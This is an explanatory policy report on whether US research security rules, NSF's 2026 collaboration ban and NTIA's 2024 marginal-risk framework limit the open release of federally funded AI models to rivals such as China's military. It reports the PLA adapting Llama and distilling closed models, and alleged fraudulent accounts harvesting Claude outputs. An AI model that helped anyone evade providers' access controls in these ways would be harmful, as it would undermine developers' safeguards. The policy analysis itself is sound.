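# Research security objections to openly releasing US federally funded AI models

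## What is research security, and do its rules restrict the release of AI models?

Research security is the protection of government-supported research from foreign interference, theft and misuse. In the United States it consists mostly of grant conditions that require researchers to disclose their foreign jobs and funding, take training, and accept limits on whom they may work with. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) is one of the agencies that set these conditions. NSF's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) reports about 8,300 awards a year across some 3,000 institutions.

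Suppose a university group uses an NSF grant to train a language model and wants to post it on a public website, where anyone could download it, including a laboratory that supplies China's military. The grant makes it a federally funded model, meaning one built wholly or partly with US government money, data, staff or computing. Research security law would almost never stop the group from posting it. The rules govern who works on the project, who funds it and who its partners are, and they have very little to do with what the group publishes.

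### What an open release gives away

A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that are set during training and determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone can download, run and modify the weights of an open-weight model. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code, so other people can rebuild it or train a different version from scratch. A closed model stays on its developer's servers. Outsiders send it requests, and the developer can refuse a customer, keep records of use or switch the model off.

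Posting the weights permanently gives up all of these controls. The university cannot delete copies that others have downloaded, and taking down the original page does not affect those copies or any altered versions made from them. A license can forbid military use, but the university can enforce it only against users it can identify and take to court. Safety training offers little protection because anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to remove it. NSF can end a grant or partnership that turns out badly, but it has no equivalent way to withdraw a released model.

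A permanent release may do a lot of harm or very little, so analysts assess its marginal risk, which is the risk that an open release adds beyond what closed models and other existing technology already pose. They compare releasing the model with keeping its weights private. If anyone can already download a stronger model, releasing the university's model adds almost no risk, however alarming its abilities look in isolation. But a small and otherwise unimpressive model could add considerable risk if the group trained it on government measurements that nobody else has. For a fully open release, the comparison has to cover each component, because ordinary weights may be released with an unusual dataset. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a Commerce Department agency, also used marginal risk as the test in its 2024 report on open-weight models.

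### The default of openness

The policy that favors the university dates from September 1985, when President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) after several years of argument about Soviet access to American university science. It covers fundamental research, which it defines as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. The definition excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the funding agency is to classify the work, and it should decide before making the award whether to do so. The agency may not restrict how researchers conduct or report unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides otherwise.

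NSF still treats the directive as good policy. In its guidelines for research security analytics, NSF cites a review it commissioned in 2019 from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the government on security. JASON recommended that NSF support reaffirming the directive's principles, so that fundamental research remains "unrestricted to the fullest extent possible."

Under NSDD-189, the government can classify the work on the university's model, restrict it under a statute, or leave it alone. The statutory exception allows export controls, which require a license to send certain technology abroad. There is some doubt, though, about whether model weights are a product of fundamental research. Academic AI groups ordinarily publish their weights, which supports treating them as one. But a model that engineers have refined into a working tool looks more like development than a paper describing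 it does, and the 1985 directive does not define the boundary between research and development. A presidential directive also offers weak protection, because a later president can replace it and Congress can override it with legislation.

### The turn towards protection

By the late 2010s, the government's main worry was that researchers were concealing foreign ties. Officials had found federal grant holders who were drawing undeclared salaries or running undeclared laboratories in China. President Trump responded in January 2021 with National Security Presidential Memorandum 33 (NSPM-33), which directs agencies to protect government-supported research from foreign government interference and exploitation. According to NSF's summary, agencies must collect specific disclosures from researchers, look for violations, and share information about violators with one another and with law enforcement.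 Institutions that receive more than $50 million a year in federal science funding must certify that they run a research security program. These rules concern what researchers tell the government about themselves, and they add no limits on publishing for a group that has disclosed everything.

Congress put much of the same program into law in the CHIPS and Science Act, which President Biden signed in August 2022. The provisions that matter most here are these:

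| Section | Requirement | What it governs |
|---|---|---|
| 10632 | Keeps members of malign foreign talent recruitment programs off federally funded projects | People |
| 10634 | Research security training for the main researchers on a project | People |
| 10339B | Universities report support of $50,000 or more from countries of concern | Money |
| 10338 | An organization to share information about research security risks | Advice, including on collaboration |
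| 10339 | An NSF plan to identify research that may involve controlled information | Access to information |

A foreign talent recruitment program pays researchers to bring their work or skills to another country. Under the Act, such a program can count as malign if a country of concern sponsors it and the contract has the researcher hand over, without authorization, nonpublic information developed with a federal award. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and the Secretary of State can add others. The condition on nonpublic information covers unreleased model weights that a professor privately sends to a Chinese sponsor under such a contract, but not weights the university has already posted publicly.

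Section 10632 also contains the Act's closest thing to a direct answer. It says that agencies' talent program policies generally must not prohibit researchers from publishing written materials on scientific information that the law does not otherwise control, or from joining open and reciprocal international exchanges. The exception is activities that certain listed foreign institutions and programs fund, organize or manage. It is debatable whether model weights count as "written materials", but the clause shows that Congress wanted to target secret transfers without interfering with publication.

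The training requirement is lighter. According to NSF's *Important Notice No. 149* (2025), each senior researcher must complete the training within the 12 months before submitting a proposal. It covers topics including cybersecurity, foreign interference, disclosure and conflicts of interest. Universities must separately have a plan to teach students and staff on NSF awards about export control rules. People who complete this training should at least know to ask whether a model needs an export license before it is put online, but those who run the training have no authority to answer that question or delay the release.

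The money rule covers only what a university receives. NSF counts gifts and contracts together, by source and by year, and its definition of a gift includes research data, licenses and equipment time. If a Chinese cloud company gave the university $60,000 worth of computing to train the model, the university would have to report it, but it would not have to report the same company later downloading the finished weights, which might be worth far more to the company. A neighboring provision, section 10339A, denies NSF funds to universities that have agreements with Confucius Institutes (Chinese-funded language and culture centers) unless they obtain a waiver, but it does not restrict publication either.

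Section 10339 is the only one of the five that concerns the content of research. It directs NSF, in consultation with the Director of National Intelligence, to plan how to identify the research areas it supports that may involve classified or controlled unclassified information, and to be careful about who gets access. Controlled unclassified information is not secret, but law or policy still requires people to safeguard it. Details of weaknesses in a power grid are an example. A model can memorize parts of its training data and reproduce them on request, so if the group had trained on controlled data, the duty to safeguard that data would plausibly extend to the weights, and posting them could be a breach. This is an inference from how models work, and Congress did not write it into the law. It would not apply to a model trained on public text.

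NSF has one other process, called TRUST, for reviewing the research itself. NSF began piloting it on quantum research proposals in 2024. Reviewers check a researcher's foreign appointments and disclosures, then consider whether the project has foreseeable national security applications. However, this review happens at the proposal stage, before there is a model to release.

### SECURE

The information-sharing organization that Congress ordered is called SECURE, short for Safeguarding the Entire Community of the U.S. Research Ecosystem. NSF announced it in July 2024 as a five-year, $67 million investment. The University of Washington received $50 million to lead the SECURE Center, which collects and shares information about risks, trains researchers and acts as a go-between for universities and funding agencies. Nine other institutions support the Center, which has five regional centers. Texas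 A&M University received $17 million for SECURE Analytics, which produces risk models and surveys of the research landscape.

SECURE has no power over publication. NSF gave it informational functions, and its stated purpose is to help the research community make its own decisions. A university worried about its model could presumably ask SECURE who might misuse it, but the university would still decide whether to post it. SECURE's clearest product so far is a shortened training course. NSF reported that by November 2025 five agencies accepted the course as meeting their training requirements: NSF, the National Institutes of Health and the Departments of Energy, Defense and Agriculture. SECURE is now about halfway through its funding, which on the original schedule lasts until 2029.

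### NSF's 2026 ban on collaboration

NSF adopted a much stricter policy in a letter to the research community dated July 8, 2026, *Prohibition on Collaborations with Restricted Entities*. NSF money may no longer pay for research in collaboration with restricted entities or their employees. Restricted entities are organizations on US government lists that limit dealings with them on security or foreign policy grounds. Senior researchers on an NSF award may not hold a position with a restricted entity or take its research funding while the award lasts, and both they and their university must certify compliance when they submit a proposal. NSF had previously handled such ties case by case, according to *US National Science Foundation to ban projects with flagged Chinese institutions* (Quaggin, 2026). NSF reasoned that the government had already judged these organizations to be a risk, and that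 trying to reduce the risk project by project was "not sufficient."

Sources disagree on how many Chinese universities the ban covers. SEJ's *New NSF Policy Would Ban Most Collaborations With Chinese Scientists* (2026), a news digest item, quotes a report that the ban covers nearly all Chinese research institutions. *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026), from the American Institute of Physics (AIP), describes lists that include many Chinese companies, such as Huawei, and some Chinese universities. AIP's narrower account fits the letter better, because the ban applies to named organizations and not to a country.

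NSF planned to introduce the ban in fiscal year 2027, which began on October 1, 2026, together with a rewrite of its general grant rules. The new rules were still a proposal in early December, but according to the University of South Alabama's *Research Security* page, NSF has already begun applying the restrictions in some reviews.

McKenzie (2026), in *Research Groups Urge NSF to Refine International Collaboration Restrictions*, reported on December 4 that research organizations still object to the proposal because they expect it to complicate compliance at universities and discourage collaborations that benefit the United States. Lawyers at the firm Steptoe pointed out one compliance problem in *New NSF Policy on Collaborations with Restricted Entities Raises Significant Compliance Risks*. The letter does not define "research collaboration", although a reckless false certification can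 bring penalties under the False Claims Act.

Steptoe was writing about grants in general, but the point applies more strongly to open models, because work on them often continues in public after release. An engineer at Huawei who downloads the university's model is not collaborating with anyone in the ordinary sense. But if the engineer then sends in a correction to the training code and the university accepts it, that might well count as collaboration with an employee of a restricted entity on research that an NSF award paid for. A cautious university could decide to stop taking outside contributions, or not to publish the code at all, so the ban could discourage open release even though it doesn't mention it.

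The objection from China is about legal authority. Science and Technology Daily's *NSF's China Entity Ban Risks Undermining Scientific Collaboration* (2026) argues that the government drew up these lists for other purposes. The Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, for instance, mainly keeps them out of US military supply chains. In the Chinese-language version, Hu Dingkun (2026) adds that US export rules exempt published fundamental research, so the Commerce Department's Entity List cannot bar joint papers. This describes the lists fairly but is a weak argument against NSF, because NSF is setting a condition on its own funding and does not need the Entity List to forbid anything. Hu's point does show that listing a university does not, by itself, keep published research away from it.

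### Immediate public access

The revised grant rules that contain the ban would also require researchers to make their work public sooner. NSF released the first draft in June 2026. According to *NSF Proposes Sweeping Revision to PAPPG* (Cobb, 2026), the draft ends the 12-month delay that NSF had allowed before papers became free to read. Researchers would have to provide public access immediately on publication and deposit both the accepted manuscript and the underlying datasets in NSF's repository. Weights are neither a manuscript nor, in the usual sense of the word, a dataset, so the draft does not appear to require the university to post its model. But researchers would have to deposit any training data that count as the data underlying a paper, which would move the project some way towards a fully open release.

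The June draft drew more than 3,200 comments, many about provisions that anticipated a separate rule from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB). Knott (2026) reported in *NSF Walks Back Changes to Grant Rules* that NSF removed those provisions and that Congress has stopped OMB from acting on its rule until December 11. The OMB proposal could go further than NSF's ban. It is modeled on the Wolf Amendment, which also limits collaboration. According to China Daily, the amendment bars scientists from using NASA money for bilateral collaboration with China.

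NSF published its revised draft on October 28. A letter from the Federation of American Societies for Experimental Biology, or FASEB (2026), describes the changes. NSF tied the ban to named lists and returned to the definitions in the CHIPS and Science Act, which should answer the American Council on Education's (2026) August complaint about an inflated definition of talent programs. It kept the protection for open and reciprocal scientific exchange. It also dropped a plan to stop grants from paying publication costs, which FASEB had called inconsistent with requiring immediate public access, but kept the access requirement.

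### A barred partner can still download the model

Suppose the university group has a potential partner at the Harbin Institute of Technology, which the Commerce Department added to the Entity List in 2020. Once the ban takes effect, the group cannot use its grant to write the training code with this partner, and its senior members cannot accept the partner's funding. On the day of release, the partner can still download the weights, as anyone can, and get the paper and its data from NSF's repository. No research security rule requires the university to prevent this or to find out whether it happened.

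One can call this a loophole. NSF has concluded that no safeguard makes it acceptable to work with these organizations on a funded project, even though an American researcher would be present. It seems odd, then, to let the same organizations have the finished product with no safeguard. It is odder for a model than for a paper, because a reader needs skill and equipment to turn a paper into something useful, whereas a downloaded model runs as it is.

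The other reading is that the gap is deliberate and follows from protecting open science. A ban on collaboration protects things that a partner gets but a download does not include, such as unpublished results, early access, the researchers' know-how and some influence over what they do next. Published results go to everyone at once, including American companies and laboratories, and NSDD-189 rests on the judgment that the country gains more from this than its rivals do. The documents support this reading for papers and data, because NSF put the ban and the access requirement into the same set of rules and kept both when it revised them. The support is weaker for model weights. NSDD-189 dates from 1985, and Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act a few months before ChatGPT appeared, so probably no one involved in either was thinking about a research result that a foreign military could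 use within hours of its release.

The obvious way to close the gap is for an agency to make its approval a condition of the grant, so that the university can't release any weights without it. But a project that accepts such a condition generally stops counting as fundamental research under the export rules, and the university might then need licenses before some of its foreign students could work on the model.

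## What would China gain from openly released, federally funded models?

Losing fundamental research status would seriously harm a university, so it matters how much a Chinese military laboratory would gain from downloading an openly released model. The case that it would gain a lot rests on four claims, which are easy to confuse but need different evidence.

Open releases could undercut US export controls on chips, according to *Geopolitical Considerations*, a chapter of NTIA's 2024 report. In October 2022 the United States imposed controls on the most powerful chips for training language models, and Chinese developers have been short of computing power ever since. Because downloaded weights are already trained, the chapter argues, a country with American weights could have a similarly capable model without the same investment in semiconductors.

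The same chapter also lists military uses for which China or another country of concern might adapt an open model, including target recognition, signal jamming and the control of drone swarms. A laboratory there would run the model on its own machines, so the American developer would not find out how it was being used.

The claim about data applies more strongly to federally funded models than to commercial ones. Government laboratories hold measurements and simulations that no company has, and anyone who downloads a model trained on them may gain some of that knowledge. This argument, which extends the concern about controlled data to model weights, does not appear in NTIA's chapter.

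A final objection is that taxpayers would be subsidizing a competitor. The House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party has made this complaint about research partnerships. Its *Summary of Select Committee Investigation into CCP Influence in American Higher Education* (2024) accused China of exploiting federally funded research to "drive military advancement using American taxpayer dollars." The same complaint extends to a model that Americans pay for and the People's Liberation Army (PLA) gets free.

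### Does a download get around the chip controls?

Downloading a trained model saves a great deal of computing. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the training data. Running the model takes about two per parameter for every token it processes. Training on 15 trillion tokens therefore uses as much computing as writing 45 trillion tokens with the finished model. A laboratory with a few dozen good chips could run the finished model continuously but could not train it.

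A Chinese laboratory that downloaded an openly released US model would still need a few dozen chips to run it. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology draw on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the People's Liberation Army (PLA) published over three years. In May 2025, a PLA research laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, whose sale to China the United States restricts, for modeling work with two open-weight models, DeepSeek-70B and Qwen-32B. Both models were free, but the laboratory still wanted American hardware to run them. The documents record requests, not deliveries, and McFaul and Bresnick say they cannot tell how many American chips the PLA uses.

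The chip claim also depends on what else the laboratory could download. When NTIA wrote its chapter, many American open models were better than most closed models from other countries, so American weights did offer a shortcut. Chinese developers now publish strong models of their own. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS 2026) attributes these models to smuggled chips, data centers outside China, and distillation (training one model on the outputs of another). These are all ways around American restrictions, but none requires an American developer to release weights.

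Distillation works on closed models too. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents, which found military researchers training their own systems on outputs from OpenAI and Anthropic models. In one case, a PLA unit used OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to teach smaller models to summarize software code. The unit found no significant difference in quality between the kind of summaries its distilled model wrote and GPT-3.5's, according to *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026). The researchers had ruled out giving classified material to an outside company's model and wanted one that could run entirely inside military networks, according to *Chinese military used OpenAI, Anthropic AI outputs to train their defence systems* (2026), a summary of the Reuters story.

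Keeping weights private hinders the PLA but does not shut it out. Anthropic has accused operators linked to Alibaba of using nearly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to collect 28.8 million exchanges with its Claude models. China rejects accusations of this kind. If Anthropic is right, people will go to a lot of trouble to copy part of a leading closed model, and openly releasing a model that good would save them the trouble. The incident is much weaker evidence about the effect of releasing a model that is not among the best.

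### What has China's military done with American open models?

The best-known case is ChatBIT, which Pomfret and Pang (2024) covered for Reuters in *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*. Their article reported on a June 2024 paper by six Chinese researchers, some of them from institutes under the PLA's Academy of Military Science. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama further on 100,000 military dialogue records to gather and process intelligence and answer military questions. They hoped to use it later for strategic planning, simulation training and command decisions.

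Meta's license forbids military use, and the company told Reuters that any use by the PLA was unauthorized, but it had no practical way to enforce the ban. Accounts differ on which Llama the researchers used. Pomfret and Pang call it Llama 2 but date it to February 2023, when Meta released the original Llama. Meta offered the original's weights only to approved researchers, but someone leaked them online within about a week.

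ChatBIT's abilities are less clear. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, it beat Vicuna-13B, another model built on Llama, on two measures of how closely a model's wording matches a reference answer. In one example, it correctly described the work of the US Army Research Laboratory, which is public information. The paper did not say whether the PLA had put ChatBIT into service, and Reuters could not confirm its abilities. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president at Meta, called the 100,000 records a drop in the ocean beside the trillions of tokens that go into most models. That comparison is a little unfair, because a small amount of specialized data can be enough to adapt a model that someone else has already trained.

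Two other cases are closer to combat. Researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China, a state aircraft maker, used Llama 2 to choose settings for jamming enemy radar while a second system made rapid tactical adjustments. In their simulation, this raised the score for jamming strategies by about 25 to 31 percent. At NORINCO, a state arms manufacturer, researchers explored using Llama 2 to direct simulated forces in training exercises. These papers are good evidence that Chinese defense researchers found American weights useful for experiments, but not that any weapon or unit depends on them.

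In *Artificial Eyes*, a report for the security company Recorded Future, Haver (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defense industry had built intelligence tools using models from Meta, OpenAI, BigScience and several Chinese developers. BigScience, an international research project, trained its open model, BLOOM, on a French public supercomputer. BLOOM is therefore the nearest precedent here for a government-funded model reaching the PLA. Haver also warned that Chinese contractors have reason to exaggerate how well their tools work.

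The "DeepSeek-70B" named in the May 2025 request for H100 chips was probably also built on an American model. DeepSeek had made a 70-billion-parameter model by retraining Meta's Llama 3.3 on outputs from its own R1 model.

Most of the recent evidence, however, concerns Chinese models. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, from October 2025, found dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months for tools built on DeepSeek. PLA writers valued DeepSeek partly because, as a Chinese model, it reduced their dependence on Western suppliers. By November 2026 the PLA had also explored using Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot's Kimi and MiniMax's models on isolated networks, according to *China's Military Uses AI for Cyber Drills, US Report Raises Concerns* (2026). The apparent shift to Chinese models is uncertain, because Cheung estimates that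 Chinese military papers appear one to two years after the work they describe, so experiments with newer American open models may have taken place but not yet been published.

### Taxpayers and joint research

Most of the support for the subsidy claim comes from the Select Committee's investigations. These all concern joint research, in which American and Chinese scientists wrote papers together, and do not cover who downloads American models.

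The committee searched for papers that acknowledged US government support and had Chinese co-authors, then checked which of those authors belonged to institutions linked to China's military. Its September 2024 report found more than 8,800 such papers with Defense Department funding, according to NTD's *China Exploits US-Funded Research to Boost Military, Report Says*. More than 2,000 had co-authors from China's defense research and industrial base. A year later, the committee released *Fox in the Henhouse*, also about the Defense Department. The committee's announcement, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), says the report found more than 1,400 papers from projects with over $2.5 billion in funding, and that about 800 of the papers were written directly with Chinese defense entities. The $2.5 billion appears to be what the projects cost, not money that went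 to China.

A third report, *Containment Breach* (2025), examined the Department of Energy, which runs most of the national laboratories. The Select Committee, working with the House intelligence committee, found about 4,350 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that involved both department support and research relationships with Chinese entities. The Select Committee's *Investigation Reveals Energy Department Collaborated with China's Military on Research* described national laboratory scientists writing papers with partners in China's defense industry on subjects including electronic warfare and radar deception.

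Universities' main reply is that counting papers is a poor way to measure collaboration. A shared byline does not show whether two people worked together in any meaningful way. Papers also take a long time to appear, so the institution listed for an author may not be where they did the research. These objections cast more doubt on the committee's totals than on individual cases. A paper on radar deception written with a Chinese arms company is a problem even if the committee miscounted other papers.

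The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, also asked NSF to pause the SECURE program, the government's own effort to address research security risks, because the universities leading it had worked with Chinese institutions linked to the military, according to Fox News' *'Very dangerous'*.

The investigations show that federal money has supported work with organizations the government considers dangerous. NSF's collaboration ban addresses that problem. Openly releasing a model is different, because someone who downloads it gets only the files. How useful those files are is a separate question.

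### Chinese open models are already ahead

The main reply to these objections is that China does not need another American model, because as of 2026 the most capable open-weight models are Chinese. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* reports that many Chinese laboratories began by building on Llama and stopped relying on American models within a few years. The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports that the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, were all Chinese in October 2026.

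The best measurements of how these models compare with closed ones are for hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two Chinese open-weight models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI gave the models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, and GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. AISI also tested attacks on simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a company network that it thinks would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in these as a closed model released almost seven months earlier.

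Overall, AISI estimated that the leading open-weight models trailed the closed frontier by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. It considered the network result weaker evidence because it had fewer network tests, and it warned against applying the estimate to anything but hacking. It also said the gap was no basis for predicting whether open models would match the large jump closed models made in April 2026 with Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

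On November 20, 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese models. It cites a September finding by an American developer that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Five months before that finding, Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. Zhipu is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, and people linked to a PLA cyber unit have repeatedly visited its headquarters.

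These figures put a rough limit on what China could gain from a general-purpose American release. Even if an agency published a model as good as the best closed ones, the PLA would get its hacking abilities only some months before Chinese developers released something similar. Those months could still matter because, as AISI points out, defenders use them to prepare. A model already behind the Chinese ones would give the PLA no head start.

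The two committees also treat the lack of a competitive American open-weight model as a security problem in itself. They fear that American companies will come to depend on Chinese models, much as rural phone carriers came to depend on Huawei equipment that Congress later spent billions of dollars replacing. Their 12 recommendations include an American open-weight initiative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the Homeland Security Committee, want the administration to give American open-weight developers access to federal computing resources. Moolenaar's committee spent years documenting how China benefits from federally funded research, but models built with those resources would also be federally funded, and China could download them.

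Many others agree with him. RAND's *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition* (Daniels and Dohmen, 2026) calls for stronger support for American open models. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a legal safe harbor for open weights. In September, a bill to promote American open-source models advanced in Congress, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

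The Jamestown Foundation's 2024 article called for stronger oversight of open models after ChatBIT, and McFaul and Bresnick want tighter limits on chips. NTIA described the dangers but concluded that the marginal risk to military and intelligence research was unknown. None of these sources proposes restricting federally funded models specifically, so the case for doing so has to be assembled from arguments about commercial models, chips and joint research.

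### Two hypothetical releases

The strength of the argument depends on the model. Suppose the university group from the NSF example releases a general language model that was trained on public text and is weaker than GLM-5.2. Now suppose a national laboratory releases a model that predicts how heat-shield materials behave at very high speeds. The laboratory trained it on decades of its own test measurements and on supercomputer simulations. None of these data exist anywhere else.

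| Claim | Weaker general model | Heat-shield model |
|---|---|---|
| It saves China computing power | No, because better Chinese weights are free | Yes, because it replaces costly simulations |
| China's military can adapt it | Yes, but with almost no added benefit | Yes, for missiles and spacecraft |
| It carries sensitive federal data | No | Yes |
| Taxpayers subsidize a competitor | Only slightly | Yes |

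The PLA could turn the university's model into another ChatBIT, but it would get a better one by starting from DeepSeek or Qwen. It would probably also prefer a Chinese model, given how much PLA writers value home-grown technology. Some PLA analysts already worry about tampering in the open-source parts of DeepSeek's software, and they would presumably trust a model funded by the US government even less.

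Part of the objection could still hold if the university's model were fully open. NTIA notes that foreign developers can learn about design and training methods from a released model, and they can learn more from training code than from weights. If the group had found a much cheaper way to train, the method could be valuable to Chinese laboratories even though the model was mediocre. But the group would probably describe the method in its paper anyway, so withholding the weights would do little to protect it.

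The heat-shield model would be far smaller than a language model and might do badly on any general test of AI ability. Its value to a rival would come from the simulations and measurements behind it. The model might take seconds to do a simulation that takes days on a supercomputer, so it would give a Chinese weapons laboratory the benefit of computing that the chip controls make scarce. The Chinese laboratory could also query the model millions of times to closely approximate the US laboratory's measurements, even if the model had memorized none of them. There would be no Chinese alternative, so nearly all of the risk would be marginal risk.

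The Chinese laboratory would still have some difficulty using the model, because such models are often unreliable outside the range of their training data. Without running its own tests, the laboratory could not easily tell which predictions to trust. American space companies would also lose a useful tool if the national laboratory kept the model private.

If the measurements were classified or export-controlled, the national laboratory would already have strong legal reasons not to post the model. If they were all in published papers, the data claim would fail. The difficult case is when some measurements are unpublished, each is unclassified and harmless by itself, nobody has marked the collection as sensitive, and the model makes all of it usable at once.

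## What did the 2024 NTIA report conclude, and does it hold for government-funded models?

*Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which NTIA published on July 30, 2024, is the US government's main study of open-weight models. NTIA advised the government not to restrict open weights yet, but to develop the ability to do so in case the evidence changed. It had developers such as Meta and Mistral in mind. Its method of weighing risk works just as well for federally funded models, but its reasons for not restricting weights apply less well to them, because a funder has options that a regulator lacks.

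### Which models the report covered

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI required the Commerce Department to consult the public and report on the risks and benefits of dual-use foundation models with widely available weights. NTIA asked for comments in February 2024, received 332, and held two public events.

The order defined a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters, is trained on broad data and works in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easy to modify to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, such as helping non-experts make biological weapons or finding and exploiting software flaws. A model that meets these criteria is still covered if it has had safety training.

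NTIA used a cutoff of 10 billion parameters but recognized that smaller models can be capable too. Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 beat the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on a number of benchmarks. Some biological design tools, which help scientists design proteins or DNA, had only hundreds of millions of parameters, and NTIA thought the capable ones deserved attention whatever their size. Even so, its recommendation covers only large, general models. It therefore leaves out the heat-shield model, which is small and specialized but has the strongest security case against release.

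None of the report's chapters deals with government-funded models. The report mentions public money mainly as a way to support open models. NTIA called the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers access to computing, a promising way to subsidize these models, but it did not propose release terms for the subsidy.

### NTIA's test and its three options

NTIA counted a risk from open weights as marginal only if it was greater than the risk from a similar closed model, from existing technology such as search engines and smaller models, and from weights that people could already download. For example, if a textbook explains how to grow a dangerous bacterium as well as a model does, the model's explanation is not a marginal risk. NTIA added that releasing an unsafe model is not wise just because equally unsafe ones exist.

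The government could restrict model weights, monitor the field and prepare to act, or accept and promote openness. Restriction might mean a ban on release, export controls, or a staged release that starts with approved users and widens if nothing goes wrong. NTIA thought the main advantages of restriction were that it could keep models trained on biological data away from people who want weapons and deny countries of concern a base for their own research.

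NTIA listed more drawbacks than benefits to restricting open models. Outside researchers would find it harder to examine models and fix their faults, which would slow work on safety. Investment and talent might move to countries with looser rules. If those countries released similar models, the risks would remain and the United States would have less control over them. NTIA expected narrow restrictions to do less harm than broad ones.

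Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights, as some courts have held for software code. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, the web version of this discussion, lists Mozilla among those who made such arguments and cites an article in which Alan Rozenshtein denies any general right to distribute weights.

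Promoting openness, for example through subsidies or government purchasing, would help small firms and academic researchers but leave the government less able to understand or respond to new dangers. NTIA chose monitoring, even though it would cost public money and burden companies with disclosures, and might not reduce the risks much if the government did it badly.

NTIA's 2024 report did not recommend restricting open models because the evidence of risk was limited. It judged that no model, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It could not say how much open models would help hackers, who already had plenty of free tools. Part of the difficulty was that researchers mostly study models that are already out, so proof that a model is dangerous may arrive only after its release. The lack of evidence in 2024 therefore weakens the case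 for restriction, but it is poor evidence that open models are safe.

### How monitoring was supposed to lead to action

NTIA wanted the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and then act on it. To collect evidence, the government would test models, including closed ones, because open models tend to acquire the same abilities later. For each risk, officials would choose indicators, set a threshold for each indicator and list possible responses in advance.

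Officials would evaluate the evidence by comparing the indicators with the thresholds. They would also track the "policymaking runway", NTIA's term for the time between a leading closed model gaining an ability and an open model matching it. Restrictions are most effective during that period, since nobody can remove an ability from open models once one has it. The government would consider intervening if a risk crossed its threshold and the marginal risks substantially outweighed the marginal benefits.

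The report's appendix gives an example in which a model helps someone build a weapon. The two indicators are how much training the person still needs, from a doctorate down to none, and how hard the materials are to get. If the model helps only people with doctorates, and only heavily regulated suppliers sell the materials, the government does nothing. If someone with a specialized master's degree could succeed with materials from an unregulated specialty supplier, the government should consider restricting either the weights or the materials. NTIA meant this as an illustration and did not propose real thresholds. It also admitted that the government lacked the capacity to monitor many of these risks.

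### A funder has more power than a regulator

A foreign laboratory can do the same things with a model whoever paid for it, so federal funding does not change the marginal risk. Funding does give the government another way to restrict release. The government would need legal authority over private publication to stop Meta from posting weights, and would probably have to defend that authority in court. With the university group, NSF could in principle write a condition into the grant, which the university would be free to turn down. The condition might require tests before release, a period of access for approved researchers only, or the agency's permission.

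This power has limits. NSDD-189 directs agencies not to restrict unclassified fundamental research unless a statute provides for it. The Constitution may also limit the power. In *Stanford University v. Sullivan* (1991), a federal district court struck down a contract clause that let the National Institutes of Health block publication of preliminary results from artificial heart research it funded. That decision does not bind other courts, and it concerned research findings, not software. But a grant condition that let an agency veto a release without stating its criteria would be open to the same challenge.

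Some of NTIA's arguments against restriction are weaker when the government is the funder. A condition on one grant won't drive companies abroad, and it is about as narrow as a restriction can be. The funding agency can also find out what data the group will use before training starts and require tests before release, which solves much of the timing problem NTIA raised.

The other arguments for openness are at least as strong for government-funded models. Foreign developers would still publish their own models, and grant conditions would reach far fewer models than regulation would. NTIA also expected much of the benefit of openness to come from academic research, because researchers there build on one another's work. Taxpayers have a fair claim to use what they paid for. Public funding therefore makes restriction much easier to impose but only a little easier to justify. It is a good reason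 to require tests before release, but an agency that wants to withhold a model still needs evidence about that model.

### What the export rules exempt

Grant conditions also affect how export controls apply to the work. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main export controls on civilian technology with military uses. These controls generally do not cover unclassified technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on, according to *§ 734.7 Published* in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations.

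A neighboring rule, section 734.8, exempts work that has not come out yet. Under BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*, the export rules do not cover the results of fundamental research that the researchers intend to publish and are free to publish. Restrictions that researchers accept for national security reasons can take the work out of this exemption, so the wording of a grant matters a good deal:

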